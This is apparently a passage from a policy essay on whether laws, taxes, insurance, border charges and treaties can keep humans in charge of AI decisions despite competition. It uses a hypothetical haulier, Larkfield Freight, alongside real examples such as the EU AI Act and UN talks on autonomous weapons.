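The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law's stated reasons are that technical standards were late, some countries had not set up enforcement authorities, and going ahead could have raised costs a lot.

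Competitiveness was also a stated reason for the amendment. The original proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), opens with a commitment to strengthen competitiveness, and the Commission's slides for member states, *Digital Omnibus* (2025), describe simplification as a tool that supports it. When the Council adopted the amendment, Cyprus's deputy minister Marilena Raouna called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union", as quoted in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

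This looks like competitive pressure affecting a bloc of 27 countries, but the evidence is mixed. The Commission estimated that its proposed changes would save between €297 million and €433 million. That is about 0.002% of the EU's annual output, so these compliance costs are unlikely to have been holding Europe back. The standards were in fact late. Legislators also left the text of Article 14, which requires human oversight, unchanged. They would presumably have cut it if they were convinced that oversight was ruining their industry.

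On the other hand, a postponement can lead to further changes. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), a paper from a technology industry group, called for the pause so that legislators could examine whether the Act works and where to change it. The amendment also exempts any type of system that a supplier has lawfully put on the market before the new date, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A vendor of hiring software can therefore launch a product in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting the duties. The vendor would lose the exemption if it made major improvements, which gives some protection because AI products date quickly.

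#### The Brussels effect

EU rules can reduce foreign firms' advantage by spreading beyond Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. A company that sells worldwide may find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to make two versions of a product, and other governments may copy the rules. Apple, for instance, put the charging socket that the EU required on iPhones worldwide.

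AI companies have responded in both ways. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, and they sell largely the same models around the world. Meta refused to sign. In 2024, Apple and Meta had held back some AI products from Europe and sold them elsewhere, which is the opposite of the Brussels effect.

Not many governments have followed the EU either. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) compares the EU with seven countries as of August 2026. South Korea has a comprehensive AI law, which also requires human oversight of high-impact systems. Japan's 2025 law relies on guidance and publicity and has no penalties for private firms. Singapore's framework is voluntary, and Britain leaves AI to existing regulators. The United States has no comprehensive federal law.

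The EU's oversight duties haven't started, so nobody can yet observe firms applying them outside the EU. When they do start, override buttons will probably spread to other markets as easily as approval screens built for public buyers would. But unlike an employer in Dublin, an employer in Texas won't have to pay a trained person to use them.

### Standards, liability and insurance

Article 14 is so general that someone has to spell out what effective oversight means, and European standards bodies are working on this. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a draft standard on human oversight, published in September 2026, with requirements and guidance for organisations that supply AI systems. Following such a standard is voluntary, but once the Commission formally recognises it, suppliers that follow it are presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. Other suppliers have to prove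 compliance some other way.

Courts can give standards similar force. Under a Texas law in effect since January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own review while substantially following the otherwise voluntary AI risk framework of NIST, the federal standards agency. An EU directive on defective products covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. If an injured person shows that a product broke mandatory safety rules, the court presumes that it was defective.

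Courts can also hold firms liable for what they delegate. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. For Larkfield, this kind of liability would make the approval desk more likely to pay for itself.

Insurers charge for that risk through yearly premiums. Suppose an insurer charges Larkfield £250,000 a year to cover contracts that software signs by itself, but £50,000 if a person approves them. The £200,000 saving reduces the desk's net cost from £300,000 to £100,000. The insurer can make the discount conditional on an audit. It can also refuse to pay if it discovers after an accident that nobody was checking, so a haulier that cheated would risk the whole firm.

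Insurers have begun to treat AI as a separate risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure AI agents, wrote its own standard and ties its insurance to an audit against that standard. If customers refuse to deal with uninsured firms, any firm that wants their business will in practice have to meet a standard like this.

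Insurance affects only firms that need it, and a large company can often afford to bear its own losses. Insurers compete, so one that asks fewer questions may win customers until the claims arrive. Foreign rivals can do without the same cover unless their customers or the law require it.

Insurers pay for accidents and lawsuits, not for lost human influence, so they will charge less for unsupervised software if it causes fewer claims. In a 2024 study with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25 million miles. An insurer with figures like these would prefer that a person not drive.

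### When approval becomes a formality

A law that only requires human approval can leave a careful firm almost as badly off as it would be with no law. Larkfield's clerks, who cost £24 an hour, spend about ten minutes on each of 50,000 quotes a year. The table shows what the same approvals would cost a rival whose clerks work faster.

| Time spent on each quote | Hours a year | Wages a year |
|---|---|---|
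| 10 minutes | 8,333 | £200,000 |
| 2 minutes | 1,667 | £40,000 |
| 4 seconds | 56 | £1,333 |

A rival that has someone click through its quotes at four seconds each obeys the law and keeps nearly all of its cost advantage. It could have someone do this overnight as well. The objection's fifth premise, that a rule binding all rivals removes the disadvantage, holds only if the rule makes all of them do the work it is meant to require. If they can comply without doing that work, they will compete to comply as cheaply as possible.

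Firms have done this before. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at the American health insurer Cigna that flagged claims for doctors to reject. Over two months, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a patient's file. The work took about 100 hours in total. At three minutes a claim, it would have taken 15,000 hours and cost $2.25 million at $150 an hour. Cigna disputed the report and described the system as a way to speed up routine payments.

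Some failures come more from the law than from the firms. In 2022, the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. Article 14 has the same weakness. It requires suppliers to enable overseers to stay aware that they might trust the system too much, but that awareness doesn't stop them from doing so.

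Companies preparing for the Act also tend to treat oversight as paperwork. Deployers should be able to show who oversees a system and that this person has the training and authority to intervene, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. The person named on the chart may have no time for the job, or may be too junior to safely overrule a system the chief executive has just bought.

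Courts can apply limits on automated decisions even when a person formally makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Such a score falls under older European data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by machine. But someone has to bring such a case, and rejected applicants rarely know how long anyone spent reviewing their applications.

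Rules can be easier to check if they specify something that leaves a record. Inspectors can count crane operators, and the recorder in a lorry's cab logs every hour of driving. An approval desk's software already logs how long each quote stays open, but a clerk can leave a quote open without reading it. Inspectors could therefore also plant false quotes, as Yin and colleagues suggest employers should, and fine firms that approve them.

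A law could also cap how many decisions one person may approve in a day. If the cap were 60 quotes and clerks worked 220 days a year, a rival with Larkfield's volume would need at least four clerks, who would cost it about £170,000. Some of them might still approve every quote unread, but the rival would have to pay for their time anyway, so it would gain much less by telling them to hurry.

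## Automation taxes and charges at the border

A cap on approvals makes every haulier pay for people's time. A tax instead leaves a firm free to let software make a decision, but charges it for doing so. How well the tax works depends on what it applies to.

Larkfield Freight makes £800,000 a year if it keeps its approval desk and £1.1 million if it closes the desk. A 25% tax on profits leaves £600,000 with the desk and £825,000 without it, so closing it is still more profitable. Even a 90% tax would only narrow the difference to £30,000. A charge of £6 on every quote that no person approved would come to £300,000 on 50,000 quotes, which would cancel the gain.

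The same holds in the layoff model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. A profit tax reduces the profit from every choice by the same proportion, so the most profitable choice doesn't change. But their corrective tax, 30% of a wage per automated task, lowers the gain from automating each further task, so it reduces automation from 65% to 35%.

The tax rate doesn't have to be exactly right. A tax of 0.15 would bring automation down to 50% and achieve three-quarters of the possible gain in the firms' combined profit, counting the tax revenue as part of that profit. The corrective tax could also fall over time. If the state spent the revenue on retraining, and new jobs then replaced 60% of lost wages instead of 30%, it would drop to 0.17.

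However, this tax is set to make up for lost spending, which is a different harm from lost control. Larkfield would pay £60,000 in tax on the £200,000 of wages it saved by closing its desk, and would still gain £240,000. The tax would have to reach £300,000, one and a half times those wages, to keep the desk open.

### When the rival is abroad

The model has no foreign firms, but suppose one of its seven firms is abroad and pays no tax, while the other six pay 0.30 per task and get the revenue back in equal shares. The six firms are still better off than in the untaxed race, by 3% of their wage bill, and the foreign firm gains 9%. If only four of the seven firms are taxed, those four break even, and with fewer the taxed firms lose. But in the basic model the foreign firm can't take customers from the others, as it could in freight.

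Suppose AI at Larkfield does office work that would otherwise take 30 people at £40,000 each. A tax of 30% of those wages comes to £360,000 a year, which is 0.9% of turnover and nearly half of profit. The tax matters little on a load from Leeds to Bristol, because every British haulier pays it and freight prices can rise to cover it. But on a load to Dublin, an Irish haulier with the same software and no such tax can quote 0.9% less. If a tenth of Larkfield's sales are on that route, the tax on those sales is £36,000, out of a profit on them of about £80,000.

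Larkfield could also avoid the tax without losing any loads. A broker in Dublin could run the software and sell Larkfield finished quotes for, say, £60,000 a year. Larkfield would have no automated tasks in Britain to declare, and would save £300,000. The clerks would not get their jobs back, the Treasury would lose the revenue, and British inspectors could no longer examine the system that sets the prices.

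### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

American politicians have produced most of the recent proposals. In October 2025, a report by Senator Bernie Sanders's staff called for a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers. In August 2026, Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill to tax AI companies on their tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process. Companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more, and the rates would rise with unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The money would fund public jobs. Casar argues that such a tax, unlike a corporate tax, raises money even if layoffs come before AI companies make a profit (Common Dreams, *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*).

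Other proposals tax data centres and the electricity they use. Senator Ron Wyden suggested a tax on data-centre operators' receipts, and Representative Andrea Salinas suggested a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on the centres' electricity, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year (Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). In October, Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a 10% tax on data-centre revenue, along with a robot tax and possibly a token tax, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Сенатор от Аризоны пообещал налог на роботов, дата-центры и ИИ*, 2026).

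Sanders's own bill, from June 2026, would take half the shares of large AI companies and pay dividends to every American. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) adds that the government would get seats on the companies' boards. That could give the public some say over these companies, but it wouldn't change Larkfield's choice unless the government's board members voted to raise the price of the software or change what it does.

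Governments also have a budgetary motive for taxing automation. The United States expects $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes in 2026 and $404 billion from corporate taxes, according to official estimates in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI*. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models EU countries in which automation makes the economy 12% larger. Public deficits still grow by nearly 1% of value added, because income moves from wages to capital, which those countries tax less. Bill Gates, who wants taxes on tokens and robots, told the press that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines".

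#### A tax of £400

The token tax is the most developed of these ideas, but at the rates in Casar's bill it would hardly affect delegation. If Larkfield's software costs 40p a quote, or £20,000 a year, a 2% tax adds £400, while closing the desk saves £300,000. On an average task in OpenAI's GDPval study, a 2% token tax would be about a cent and a half, while 30% of the expert's pay would be $108. The tax also shrinks as AI gets cheaper, which is when the incentive to delegate grows.

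Tokens are also a poor measure of authority. Software that writes a long report for a manager to read and reject uses far more tokens than software that answers yes when asked whether to dismiss a driver.

A tax on each automated task avoids these problems but needs a definition of an automated task. If a firm lays off a clerk and buys software the same week, the tax authority can count the replaced job, but a haulier that started last year with no office staff has never replaced anyone. Casar's bill has the same problem with models that firms can download and run themselves. A firm running such a model pays if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), so a new haulier could argue that it has no workforce costs to reduce.

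Critics also object that the tax would slow useful technology. Brookings' *Future tax policy* summarises work by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who want governments to tax the AI services that people consume but not the AI that firms use in production. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* quotes them as writing that taxing computing power "would be like taxing steel during the industrial revolution". The token tax that Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) design in *Position* follows the same principle and exempts sales from one business to another. The exemption protects productive uses of AI, but it would also cover Larkfield and nearly every other firm deciding whether to keep people in charge.

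The third objection is relocation. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, expects a tax on computing power to drive investment abroad, and analysts at the Tax Foundation expect the same from ending tax breaks for American data centres. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens where the customer is, so a British customer would pay the same tax whether the data centre is in Kent or Iceland. The tax would still apply if data centres moved, but it would miss the Dublin broker, which is billed for its tokens in Ireland and sends Larkfield an ordinary quote. Irwin and colleagues also concede that nobody can yet reliably audit token counts from outside an AI company, or track firms that run their own models.

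They also worry that AI taxes of any kind could lead a state living on the revenue to neglect its citizens, as some oil states do. They conclude that governments should pass the tax early, before that happens. Even so, a treasury that relied on the tax would lose money whenever a firm put a person back in charge.

### Charging imports and refunding exports

The standard remedy for an untaxed foreign rival is a border adjustment, which charges imports the same tax domestic producers pay and refunds the tax on exports. Most countries already apply value-added tax this way. If Britain did the same with an automation tax, Larkfield would get back the £36,000 of tax on its Dublin loads, and the Irish haulier and the Dublin broker would owe the tax on whatever they sold in Britain.

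This would remove the foreign rival's advantage but would not persuade its government to adopt the tax. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) looks at how to persuade governments to adopt a carbon price. A country that cuts its carbon emissions pays the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit. Nordhaus calculated that countries acting separately would charge about 12% of the carbon price that would be best for all of them together. Agreements without penalties barely help, because the more countries join, the more each gains by leaving. If all countries in the model are identical, only groups of two or three are stable.

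Nordhaus proposed a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on everything they import from non-members. The table shows one case for the United States, in billions of dollars a year, with a carbon price of $25 a ton and all other rich countries already in the club.

| | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
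| 4% tariff on non-members | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Most of the gain comes from tariffs that the United States would collect from regions that had not joined. Without that income, joining would still be better by $7.4 billion. At $25 a ton, a 3% tariff was enough to secure all the possible benefits of cooperation. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff did not get every region to join, because cutting emissions that much cost many of them more than the tariff did.

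These results assume that outsiders don't retaliate, and Nordhaus accepted that the tariff would need changes to international trade law. No government has set up such a club. The G7 founded the Climate Club in 2022, but it has no tariff on outsiders, which was the incentive to join in Nordhaus's proposal.

### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU has chosen the other method and charges importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge tied to the price of EU emission permits. Making a tonne of steel in a blast furnace releases about two tonnes of carbon dioxide, so at a permit price of €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the full charge would be €150 per tonne of steel. The EU is phasing the charge in until 2034 as it withdraws the free permits that its own producers receive,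 and only 2.5% of it applies in 2026.

Foreign governments have a reason to adopt their own carbon price, because importers can deduct whatever the producer has already paid at home from the EU's border charge. If Turkey charges its steel mills €150 a tonne, it keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey passed a climate law in 2025 that provides for a carbon market, and Britain and the EU agreed the same year to work towards linking their carbon markets.

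The incentive is limited because it applies only to what a country sells to Europe. A steelmaker with one clean plant and one dirty plant can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. Nordhaus gave the example of American coal-fired power stations, which emit a great deal but would barely be affected by a charge on carbon in trade, because the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity. The EU also doesn't refund the carbon price on exports, which leaves its producers at a disadvantage abroad. The EU has also come under pressure from larger partners. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the European Commission committed to work on more flexibility in how it applies the charge.

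A similar charge on delegation would miss even more. A benefits office that lets software decide who gets disability payments exports nothing at all.

### The minimum tax and its American exemption

The global minimum tax shows how countries can remove the advantage of low taxes without imposing tariffs. Under a 2021 agreement, multinationals with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% on their profits in each country. If a company earns €100 million in a tax haven that charges 5%, other countries can collect the missing €10 million. The haven gains nothing by keeping its rate low, so it may as well collect the money itself. More than 65 countries had begun to apply the agreement by January 2026, according to CBA Newsroom's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026), and they include many traditional havens.

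That same month, the countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the two rules that let other countries collect the missing tax. Milin and Georges (2026), in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, explain that a country can still charge American companies 15% on profits they earn there. But if it doesn't, only the United States can make up the difference, and it taxes a company's foreign profits together rather than country by country. Suppose a company earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 in tax in one and nothing in the other. Under the global rules it would owe another $15 for the second country. An American tax at the same 15% would take only $10 more, because the extra $5 paid in the first country would count toward the total.

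The exemption followed American threats of punitive taxes and trade measures. President Trump had declared in 2025 that the agreement had "no force or effect" in the United States (Albany Advertiser, *Global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries*, 2026). Milin and Georges call the exemption a setback but prefer it to losing the whole system, and the countries are due to review it by 2029.

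The global minimum tax is a discouraging precedent for an automation tax, since the United States is also home to most of the leading AI companies. It has already threatened tariffs against European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries acting together would be harder to intimidate than one acting alone. That is probably true, but more than 140 countries were acting together on the minimum tax. Because the minimum tax applies to profits, even a perfect version would not change how much a firm automates.

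### Measuring who decided

Customs officers can't see the carbon emitted in making a steel bar either, but it can be estimated. A blast furnace burns a known amount of coal per tonne, auditors can compare fuel purchases with output, and the EU applies deliberately high default figures to importers that lack verified ones. Steel imports are also concentrated among relatively few importers, so the EU could exempt about 90% of importers in 2025 while covering about 99% of the emissions.

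An £800 freight quote from Dublin looks the same whether a person or software set the price. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes AI as intangible, mobile and embedded in many different services, which makes it harder to tax than physical machines. Delegation to software also can't be added up along a supply chain the way carbon emissions can. If one supplier emits a tonne and the next emits two, the product's total is three tonnes. But if software draws up a shortlist of subcontractors and a manager picks from it, there is no obvious number for how much of the decision the software made.

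Britain could copy the EU's use of default figures by presuming that software approved every imported quote and charging £6 unless the seller proved otherwise. The seller would then pay someone to spend four seconds clicking on each quote, which costs about 3p. British inspectors can plant false quotes at Larkfield to catch this, but in Dublin they would need the Irish authorities' help.

Payroll records are no better as evidence of automation. An Irish haulier with half the usual office staff may have automated the work, may have outsourced it, or may simply be well run, since efficiency varies widely within an industry.

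The measurement is easier when the foreign firm has to do part of the work in the importing country. Britain could, for instance, let Irish lorries use its roads only if they carried records of who set the drivers' hours, but it has no similar way to require records for a consultant's report emailed from abroad.

Nordhaus's uniform tariff avoids the problem. Customs officers would need to know only whether the seller's country has the tax, but the tariff would penalise a careful Irish haulier as heavily as a careless one. It would also have to be high enough to outweigh what a country gains by staying out. If holding back on delegation costs a country a share c of its output, and it sells a share x of its output to members of the club, the tariff must be at least c / x, even if the country's exporters bear the whole tariff.

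| Cost of holding back, as a share of output | Tariff needed if 30% of output goes to members | Tariff needed if 5.5% does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 18% |
| 5% | 17% | 91% |

The last column roughly fits the United States if half its exports went to members. A club could therefore put substantial pressure on a small trading country, but it would struggle to sway the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, even without retaliation. If the cost of restraint keeps growing every year, the tariff has to grow with it, and eventually members would rather leave the club than keep bearing that cost themselves.

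## Treaties on human control

A border charge works only if customs officers can tell who made a decision abroad. Under a treaty, each government would instead apply an agreed limit to its own army, offices or firms. Governments have so far discussed such limits mostly for weapons.

### One sentence on nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point. Neither president signed anything. The statement comes from a meeting summary, so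 it has no legal force, and it provides for no inspections.

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep people in control of everything critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself.

In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. His job was to advise the people who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the Lima sentence would allow software to take over that job.

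Donald Trump and Xi reached a wider understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports an interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that "no major military operation" should start without a person. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is vaguer still. It says Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to settle what counts as a major action. A single approval could cover a thousand strikes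 if a whole bombing campaign counts as one operation.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks have produced a much more detailed text. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains. A group of government experts worked on the text over three years, in 30 days of formal meetings, and adopted it in September 2026, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

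The definition covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without a person intervening. In a United Nations transcript, the chair stresses that this depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone with a fully automatic mode is therefore covered even if an army calls that mode secondary. Software that only recommends targets doesn't attack them, so Maven, the system that helped the United States strike more than 1,000 Iranian targets in a day, would probably fall outside the definition if people approved each strike.

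The experts' December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows what they meant by human judgement and control. It says states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself. The weapon shouldn't be able to change its mission significantly without a person, and people should be able to switch it off in time. None of this requires a person to approve each strike, so a commander could let a weapon attack tanks by itself within a set area for six hours.

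The text became weaker before the experts adopted it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states insisting on changes. The final version drops references to design and development, and to whether people can predict, explain or trace what a weapon does. A working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had supported those last requirements as a way to implement the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

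A transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that the chair also removed a paragraph on manufacturing. Some delegations refused the word "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, but "should" risked weakening duties that states already had.

France reminded the other delegations that the text wasn't a treaty. Turkey stated for the record that the text created no new obligations and didn't require anyone to share source code. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of human control. The December draft provided for investigations of possible violations, but only through each state's internal mechanisms.

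By September, 70 of the 128 parties supported negotiating binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed such negotiations at the review conference in Geneva in November. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the United States and Russia opposed binding rules and some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument. The experts now have two years to write it and to recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

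Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus forum. A month earlier, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. But a treaty without the main military powers would not bind the states whose weapons its members fear most.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain's proposal is the newest and the least developed. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He wants G20 members, including the United States, China and Russia, to sign it at a summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

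*We need to draw a line in the sand*, from 10 Downing Street, sets out four aims, but there is no text of an agreement yet. The aims are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI is a force for good. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. G20 agreements are normally political declarations, which a member can ignore without breaking international law. Trump had already dismissed international guardrails in September, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

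Outside checks on developers would go further than anything in the US-Chinese statements, but they wouldn't reveal how much a government or firm delegates to AI. Larkfield Freight's software could do exactly what the board wants, and stop whenever the board tells it to, and drivers could still have no person to talk to about their hours. On the day Burnham spoke, OpenAI's leaders proposed a different kind of agreement, which would limit how capable AI may become rather than what people hand over to it.

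### How the Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive

A country loses nothing by staying out of any of these arrangements. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did restrict trade with non-members. From 1990, its members banned imports of the main chemicals from non-members, and they later banned exports to them. They also stopped buying non-members' fridges and air conditioners that contained the chemicals.

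Under the trade bans, a country outside the protocol could keep making these goods but could sell them only to other outsiders. Each new member shrank that market, which gave other countries more reason to join or stay. In the climate agreements without penalties that Nordhaus studied, each new member instead gives the others more reason to leave.

A country that hadn't joined could escape the bans by showing that it met the limits, so the bans didn't punish careful countries. Members also set up a fund, which has since received more than $4 billion, to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

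Ozone depletion was unusually suited to a treaty. American officials estimated that cutting the chemicals responsible would benefit the United States even if no other country cut them, and industry soon found affordable substitutes. A limit on delegation to AI could become more expensive over time, because the profit given up by anyone who adopts it grows as AI improves.

In 1993 the parties to the Montreal Protocol concluded that it wasn't feasible to ban goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals. A freight quote priced by software poses the same problem, because nothing in the quote shows how it was produced.

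Countries that wanted to copy the protocol could instead restrict trade in something physical, for instance by selling advanced AI chips only to countries that accept agreed limits on delegation. This would put pressure on most of the world, but less on the United States, which designs most of the leading chips, and China, which is building its own. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy. Chip suppliers would also need a way to check whether signatories were keeping to the limits.

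### Checking whether a person decided

In 2018, scientists found from air samples that someone was producing a banned ozone-destroying chemical, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Weapons treaties have also relied on physical evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons because they carried different warheads. AI has no equivalent yet. Researchers can partly reconstruct how a model works, but not well enough to settle a dispute between governments.

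Counting computers wouldn't show whether humans remain in control either. Inspectors could count data centres, which are large, use a lot of electricity and depend on chips from a few suppliers. But the same chips can run the same targeting software whether an officer studies each target, approves them all without studying them, or is absent. Building missiles in breach of a treaty takes years, while removing an approval step can take a few seconds, as can restoring it before inspectors arrive.

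Tamper-evident logs would help with part of this. Each entry contains a code calculated from the entry before it, so altering one entry changes every later code. Two governments could exchange their latest code every evening. The codes would reveal almost nothing about the targets, but neither government could secretly rewrite that day's record. After a disaster like the strike on the school in Minab, investigators could see from the entries who approved the target and how long that person had the file open.

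Random checks can also catch unapproved strikes if the log is honest. If 1% of strikes had no approval, inspectors who checked 300 entries at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a government planning to cheat would have somebody click to approve every target, or run the unapproved strikes on a second system that keeps no shared log. Logs make it harder to invent approval afterwards, but inspectors can't tell from them whether anyone thought about a strike before approving it.

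Inspections could measure how much human attention was available. Ten officers working eight-hour shifts have 80 hours a day between them, so if they approve 1,000 targets in a day, they can spend an average of at most 4.8 minutes on each, whatever the log shows. Inspectors could also check whether a drone has a radio link, since without one it can't receive human approval after takeoff, although a drone with a link may still attack without approval. Armies will resist such inspections, because an inspector who learns how a command system works also learns how to attack it.

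Inspectors would use exercises to test whether officers are able to refuse a target. They could slip 20 false targets into a drill, such as a hospital labelled as a fuel depot, and count how many the officers reject. They could also switch off the software and see whether people can still do the work. A country could pass by using its best officers and giving them more time than they would have in a war, so a good result would show only that it could keep people in charge if it wanted to.

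To cheat, a government that used all three methods would have to employ enough competent people, seat them in front of the real system and fake their approvals as it went along. That would cost more and involve more witnesses. Cheating would still be possible, especially in a war, when inspectors leave. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that even now, public information doesn't always reveal how far people were involved in individual attacks.

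The methods suit rare decisions better than frequent ones. Nuclear launches are so rare and important that governments can build physical locks that need two people to open them. Targeting decisions number in the thousands, and decisions on prices and job applications number in the billions.

### Why rivals would sign and keep their word

The objection from competition leads to a case for binding rules, but the same pressure might defeat those too. If a state that holds back alone loses power to its rivals, it isn't obvious why those rivals would sign a treaty that removes their advantage, or comply with it after signing.

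What a treaty must do depends on which kind of race the states are in. In an assurance game, where each state prefers to hold back if the others do, a treaty needs only to make each state confident that the others will. Nuclear launch decisions are probably close to this. A country with missiles hidden on submarines can answer an attack hours or days later, so it gains little from letting software answer at once, and a mistake by either side's software could kill everyone. The United States, Britain and France each promised to keep humans in control of these decisions before China said anything similar, and an agreement between rivals followed these unilateral measures.

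In a prisoner's dilemma, confidence isn't enough, and a state will keep its word only if it expects to pay for breaking it. Roughly, that requires

g × T < V

where g is what the state gains from each year of cheating, T is the number of years before its rivals notice, and V is what it loses when they stop holding back too. If cheating gains a state £1 billion a year and the collapse of the treaty would cost it £5 billion, it has to hide the cheating for more than five years to come out ahead. Satellites can spot a new missile field well before that. Staged approvals might go unnoticed for decades.

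V also includes only losses that the government cares about. A missile treaty protects rulers from being bombed, but a treaty that kept people in charge of benefits offices would mostly protect citizens, so an unelected ruler might not mind if it collapsed.

The record of agreements between rivals fits this fairly well.

| Agreement | In force | How rivals checked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
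| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | Satellites | The United States left so that it could build missile defences |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | Inspections and satellites | The United States accused Russia of cheating and left |
| New START, on long-range nuclear weapons | 2011–2026 | Inspections, satellites and exchanges of data | Inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired |
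| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly expanded a huge weapons programme |

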